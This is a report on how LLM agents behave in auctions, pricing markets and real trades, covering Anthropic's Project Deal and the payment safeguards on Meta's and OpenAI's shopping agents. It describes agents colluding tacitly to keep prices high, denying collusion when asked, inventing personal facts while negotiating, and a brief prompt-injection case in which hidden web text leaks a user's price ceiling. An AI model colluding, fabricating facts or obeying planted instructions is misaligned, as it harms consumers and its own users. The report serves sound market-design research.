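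The auction rules that protect a careless agent from its own errors are therefore also easier to rig. Under the second-price rule, an honest agent needs to know only its principal's value, and a member of a bidding ring needs to know only whether it is the one who should bid. A clock auction makes honest bidding even easier, but if it shows which bidders remain, the ring can also see immediately when a member breaks the agreement.

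The advantage of the first-price rule shrinks when the same bidders meet repeatedly. Suppose *n* bidders all value an item at *v*, and a random draw settles ties. If everyone bids zero, each earns *v*/*n* per round on average. A bidder who outbids the others slightly earns almost *v* once and nothing afterwards, if the others respond by bidding their full value from then on. With δ as the worth of a profit one round later compared with the same profit now, loyalty pays if

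(*v*/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *v*, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The discount factor δ must be at least 0.5 with two bidders and 0.8 with five. In a daily auction, any reasonably patient bidder would meet these minimums.

Existing experiments don't settle whether first-price or second-price auctions are safer. With one of the two prompts, Fish's GPT-4 agents bid low in repeated first-price auctions without any agreement. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, whose auction Fish's team adapted, had found the same with simple learning programs in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. No published experiment appears to have let LLM agents form bidding rings in both formats.

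The first-price rule makes most sense for a large one-off sale in which capable agents can talk and pay each other. Capable agents gain little from a simpler format, since they bid almost perfectly under the standard description of a second-price auction. For frequent auctions among cheap agents that can't easily contact each other, the second-price or clock format looks safer, because bidding errors are more likely than collusion.

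### Reserve prices

A reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, limits what a ring can gain. Honest bidding remains optimal under the second-price rule because the reserve works like one more bid. The table shows the effect with five bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100.

| | No reserve | Reserve of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue, honest competition | 66.7 | 63.9 |
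| Average revenue, all five in a ring | 0 | 58.2 |
| Chance that the item stays unsold | 0% | 17% |
| Welfare as a share of the maximum | 100% | 88% |

The reserve price costs the seller little if there is no ring and recovers most of the revenue if there is one. Its main drawback is that the item sometimes goes unsold even though somebody wants it. The seller also needs to base the reserve price on something other than recent bids in the same market, because a ring could push those down.

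These numbers come from theory, and no experiment has tested reserves against rings of LLM agents. Pricing experiments suggest that agents tend to move towards any limit they can see. GPT-6 Luna's replacement firms opened near the stated ceiling, and some agents in the next study settled on it exactly. Announcing a reserve could therefore be a problem, because bidders in a repeated first-price auction might settle on it.

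### Hiding identities and past bids

Collusion to keep bids low in repeated auctions depends on bidders recognising and punishing anyone who bids higher, so hiding names and past bids should make it harder. A bidding ring in a one-off second-price auction needs no punishment, so hiding this information would do little to prevent it.

The evidence comes from pricing experiments. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) scores prices from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). When copies of the same agent saw every past price, including the rival's, their prices stayed near 1. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the detailed history with a summary roughly halved the score. When the researchers did both, and also had the agents set a range of prices for 50 rounds at a time, the score fell to 0.13. Keppo's team similarly found that unequal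 access to market data reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%.

But hiding prices from one seller may not be enough to prevent high prices when sellers use different agents. In a market for identical goods, Bichler's team paired a Gemini 3 Flash agent that saw its rival's prices with another that did not. The first kept returning to a high price. The second could tell from its own sales that high prices worked, and priced just below the first. The average price was 0.26, compared with 0.36 when both could see prices, but competition would have brought it to about 0.13 or less. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so they show only that prices can stay high when only one seller sees its rival's prices.

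Secrecy also has a cost. Bidders who can't see other bids have more trouble detecting a seller who invents one.

### A mix of models

Mixing models is a promising way to reduce shared mistakes. In Ballestero's experiment, it reduced unwanted matches from 27% to 9%. It is a less reliable way to bring down high prices.

When Lee put two Gemini agents and two Claude agents in one market, profits were 92% of the way to the monopoly level, higher than with either model alone. The figure was 33% for two Claude and two DeepSeek agents, and 2% for a market with one agent from each of the four providers. In Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from the unmixed ones after correction for multiple comparisons, although the four-model market did in another test. The opening price seems to have mattered more than the number of models. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the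 highest average opening price of the four models, and its partners mostly settled at higher prices than they did without it.

Other differences between agents also had uneven effects on prices. In Keppo's experiments, pairing a larger DeepSeek-R1 model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two equal models. Pairing an LLM agent with a simple learning program left them only 2% to 8% above it. Yet when Bichler's team paired an LLM agent with a program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it otherwise, both reached the highest permitted price within 21 rounds. A platform would have to test the actual combinations of agents, and it usually can't choose which ones its users bring.

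### Checks on outcomes

The simplest check for collusion, asking the agent, is nearly useless. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had repeatedly reached high prices in their experiments.

Instructing agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose 2026 study Lee summarises, tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets where firms choose quantities. External enforcement reduced collusion, but a ban in the prompt did not. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* also found that oversight can curb collusion, but that urgent pressure to earn more can keep prices up even with oversight.

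Regulators can misjudge a market if they check only profits or only prices. GPT-5 nano's firms earned less than they would have under competition, even though customers paid more than a monopolist would charge, so a check on profits alone would not have caught the high prices. A regulator who checked only prices could mistake a shared bidding error for a bidding ring. Penalising only the most profitable firm can also miss the source of high prices. When Lee paired Gemini with DeepSeek, Gemini's high opening price lifted the market, but DeepSeek priced about six cents lower and earned more, so fining only DeepSeek would have left in place the agent that raised the price.

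## Trades with real goods and money

The goods in these bidding and pricing experiments were imaginary, so nobody lost anything when an agent made a bad deal. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let agents trade its employees' actual belongings, and it described the results in *Project Deal* (2026).

### One market, run four times

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. Afterwards, each participant received a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

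The agents traded for a week on Slack, a workplace messaging program. Software picked agents at random to take turns, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language without a fixed protocol, and their owners could not step in or veto a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and belongings. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everyone in two markets. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until after they had filled in a survey about all four.

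The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. On average, each person took part in about 5.4 deals, as either buyer or seller. All four markets used the same rules, so Project Deal compares agents rather than mechanisms.

### What the weaker agent cost

In the two mixed markets, participants completed 2.07 more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did (*p* = 0.001). The estimate comes from a regression with a separate baseline for each person, so it compares the same person under the two models and is not distorted by some people having more desirable things to sell. Items offered by Opus were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference could more easily be chance (*p* = 0.057).

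For prices, Anthropic gave each item a baseline instead, so that a snowboard is compared only with itself. The fitted equation is

price = item's baseline + adjustment for the market + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B*

where *S* is 1 if Opus sold the item and *B* is 1 if Opus bought it. It draws on all 782 deals in the four markets. The all-Opus markets can't reveal a difference between the models, but they help to pin down what each item usually fetches. For an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents, the equation predicts these prices:

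| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so a better agent was worth about an eighth of the price to either the buyer or the seller. Most of this gain is a transfer from the other party. If everybody upgraded from Haiku to Opus, the buyers' and sellers' effects on the price would nearly cancel, and it would rise by 23 cents.

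Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, which Haiku sold for $35.

Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so an Opus seller may have got more for an item because it found a keener buyer. The equation would then overstate Opus's skill at haggling, though the item's owner would still benefit from the higher price.

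### Losses that people do not see

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal was balanced and 1 and 7 meant it was unfair to one side or the other. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent got worse deals but didn't seem to notice.

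The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The 17–11 split among 28 people has a *p*-value of 0.345, and at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, a test of this size would detect that only about one time in six. The fairness averages may also be flawed. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku seller who earned too little and a Haiku buyer who paid too much would have pulled the average in opposite directions, so it could have stayed near 4 even if both felt cheated.

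Still, the participants had a better chance of noticing than an ordinary customer, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. The bike's owner would normally see one sale at $38 and never hear of the $65, so she couldn't correct the mistake and would have no reason to complain.

Complaints are therefore a poor safety signal for a marketplace. They will reveal other kinds of errors, such as when an employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. A platform has to look for cases like the bike, for instance by rerunning a sample of its negotiations with a stronger agent and comparing the prices. Anthropic's parallel markets show that this is feasible.

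### Friendly conditions

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some wanted to stay on good terms. One told Claude that it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". The participants risked little money and knew they would hand over the goods in person. Unlike professional sellers who deal with thousands of strangers, they had no reason to plant hidden instructions in a listing or train an agent to bluff. The losses from a weak agent could be much larger in a market with such sellers.

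The agents made things up without hostile intent. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. The outing went ahead, but an agent might also invent facts that matter to a sale, such as the condition of a used bike. Anthropic says such inventions show the risk of running a system like this without further safeguards, and that the experiment does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

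### Agents that shop for the public

Members of the public can now use shopping agents too, although the companies that sell them still let owners veto purchases. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. Meta says Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its users (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Users must approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that a second agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does only what its user has approved online.

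OpenAI's agents, called dots, keep working between conversations. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, asks for a refund.

Some dots can also make payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which OpenAI opened in November to US subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) describes the steps.

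1. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
2. She approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what she allowed.
3. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code.
4. The agent pays with the token, so neither it nor the shop ever sees the real card.

The user's approval record resembles a signed purchase mandate, which states what an agent may buy and carries the user's digital signature. The signature lets others check who authorised the mandate and that nobody has altered it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is built around such mandates. A user can sign a finished shopping basket or, if she won't be present for the purchase, sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price.

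OpenAI eventually wants users to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The American Bazaar reports that Visa plans similar controls, with spending limits, required approvals and lists of approved merchants.

### What the payment rules can stop

| Rule | Failures it can stop | Failures it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | Unwanted items, wrong quantities, a shocking total | A price that looks fair but isn't; a better offer that the agent passed over |
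| Payment token | Theft of the real card number | A bad purchase that the user approved |
| Spending limit | One very large loss | Overpaying below the limit; many small purchases, unless the limit covers their total |
| Approved shops or categories | Payments to unknown or fake shops | Bad deals at approved shops |
| Signed mandate | Changes to the order after signing; disputes over what the user authorised | Harm from an unwise authorisation |
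| Second agent that checks actions | Actions outside the user's instructions | Poor bargains within them; mistakes that both agents make |

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones for at most $200. The shop would have accepted $140, but the agent agrees to $180, so she loses $40. Every rule works as intended without preventing this loss. She approves the purchase because the screen shows the right headphones and a total below her limit, and the token keeps her card safe.

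She probably can't recover it either. ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item, but these headphones work. Visa intends to judge agents' purchases mostly by asking, as it usually does, whether the customer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. Here the merchant did, and the record of her approval proves that she meant to buy. Visa also recognises a third possibility, that "something happened in the middle", and says it is changing its tokens and data collection to deal with it. Those changes might help if an agent ordered the wrong model, but would be unlikely to help if it only bargained badly.

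An approval screen would protect the user better if it also listed the offers her agent had rejected. She could then notice if it had taken the first reply, as agents did in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. But people may not look closely. In the chip-trading experiment, players mostly sent their AI advisor's offers unchanged.

Replacing approvals with spending limits would remove this check. Project Deal gives some idea of the result, because its agents had a budget of $100 and nobody could veto their deals. A user asked for approval would probably have rejected a purchase like the duplicate snowboard, which the spending limit allowed.

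Agents also do more than make purchases. A dot needs approval to log in to a website but stays logged in until the session expires or the user clears it, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. If a hidden instruction made an agent reveal the most its user would pay, she would lose money before she saw an approval screen, and a payment token would not prevent that disclosure. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts, which could cover such actions as well as payments.

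### No outcome figures yet

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published figures on how much their agents' users pay compared with other shoppers, how often users reject a proposed purchase, or how many purchases end in a dispute. There also seems to be no publicly documented case of either agent making a seriously harmful purchase.

The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. By early December 2026, ChatGPT Wallet had been available for only three weeks, to a small group of users who had to approve every payment. And if agents typically fail by paying $180 instead of $140, those failures won't be reported as incidents.

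Some sellers have responded by blocking agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines will stop them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Fraud-detection systems also reject some legitimate purchases by agents. An agent that can't buy from the cheapest seller may settle for a more expensive one, and its user may assume it compared every seller. OpenAI, however, takes no commission on purchases for now, so it has one less reason to steer users towards expensive goods.

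### Field and laboratory

In Project Deal, as in laboratory experiments, people with weaker agents got worse prices. Opening prices may also have mattered. Opus first asked $60 for the ruby, while Haiku asked $40.

The results on instructions are harder to reconcile. Deng's team considerably changed how two agents split the gain just by telling both that they were in a hurry. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The difference shrank to about $1 once Anthropic adjusted for this. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average (*p* = 0.778).

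Anthropic's data don't establish its inference that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The participants chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may also have differed in other ways. The estimate for buyers is also too imprecise to rule out a saving of about $3 per item, more than buyers gained from having Opus. Anthropic itself cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

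Most of the other laboratory findings have not been tested in the field. Project Deal's median price was $12, too low to show whether agents become more cautious with large sums of real money. The project also didn't vary the wording of listings, test for collusion or compare different sets of rules.

When Opus sold the ruby, several interested buyers bid up its opening price, whereas Haiku let a buyer talk it down from $40 to $35. If the same buyers were interested in both markets, an ascending auction might have brought Haiku's owner a price close to what Opus got, because competition among the buyers would have replaced the seller's skill. An experimenter could test the rules by repeating Project Deal with the same mixture of models in all four markets, using free haggling in two and clock auctions in the others.
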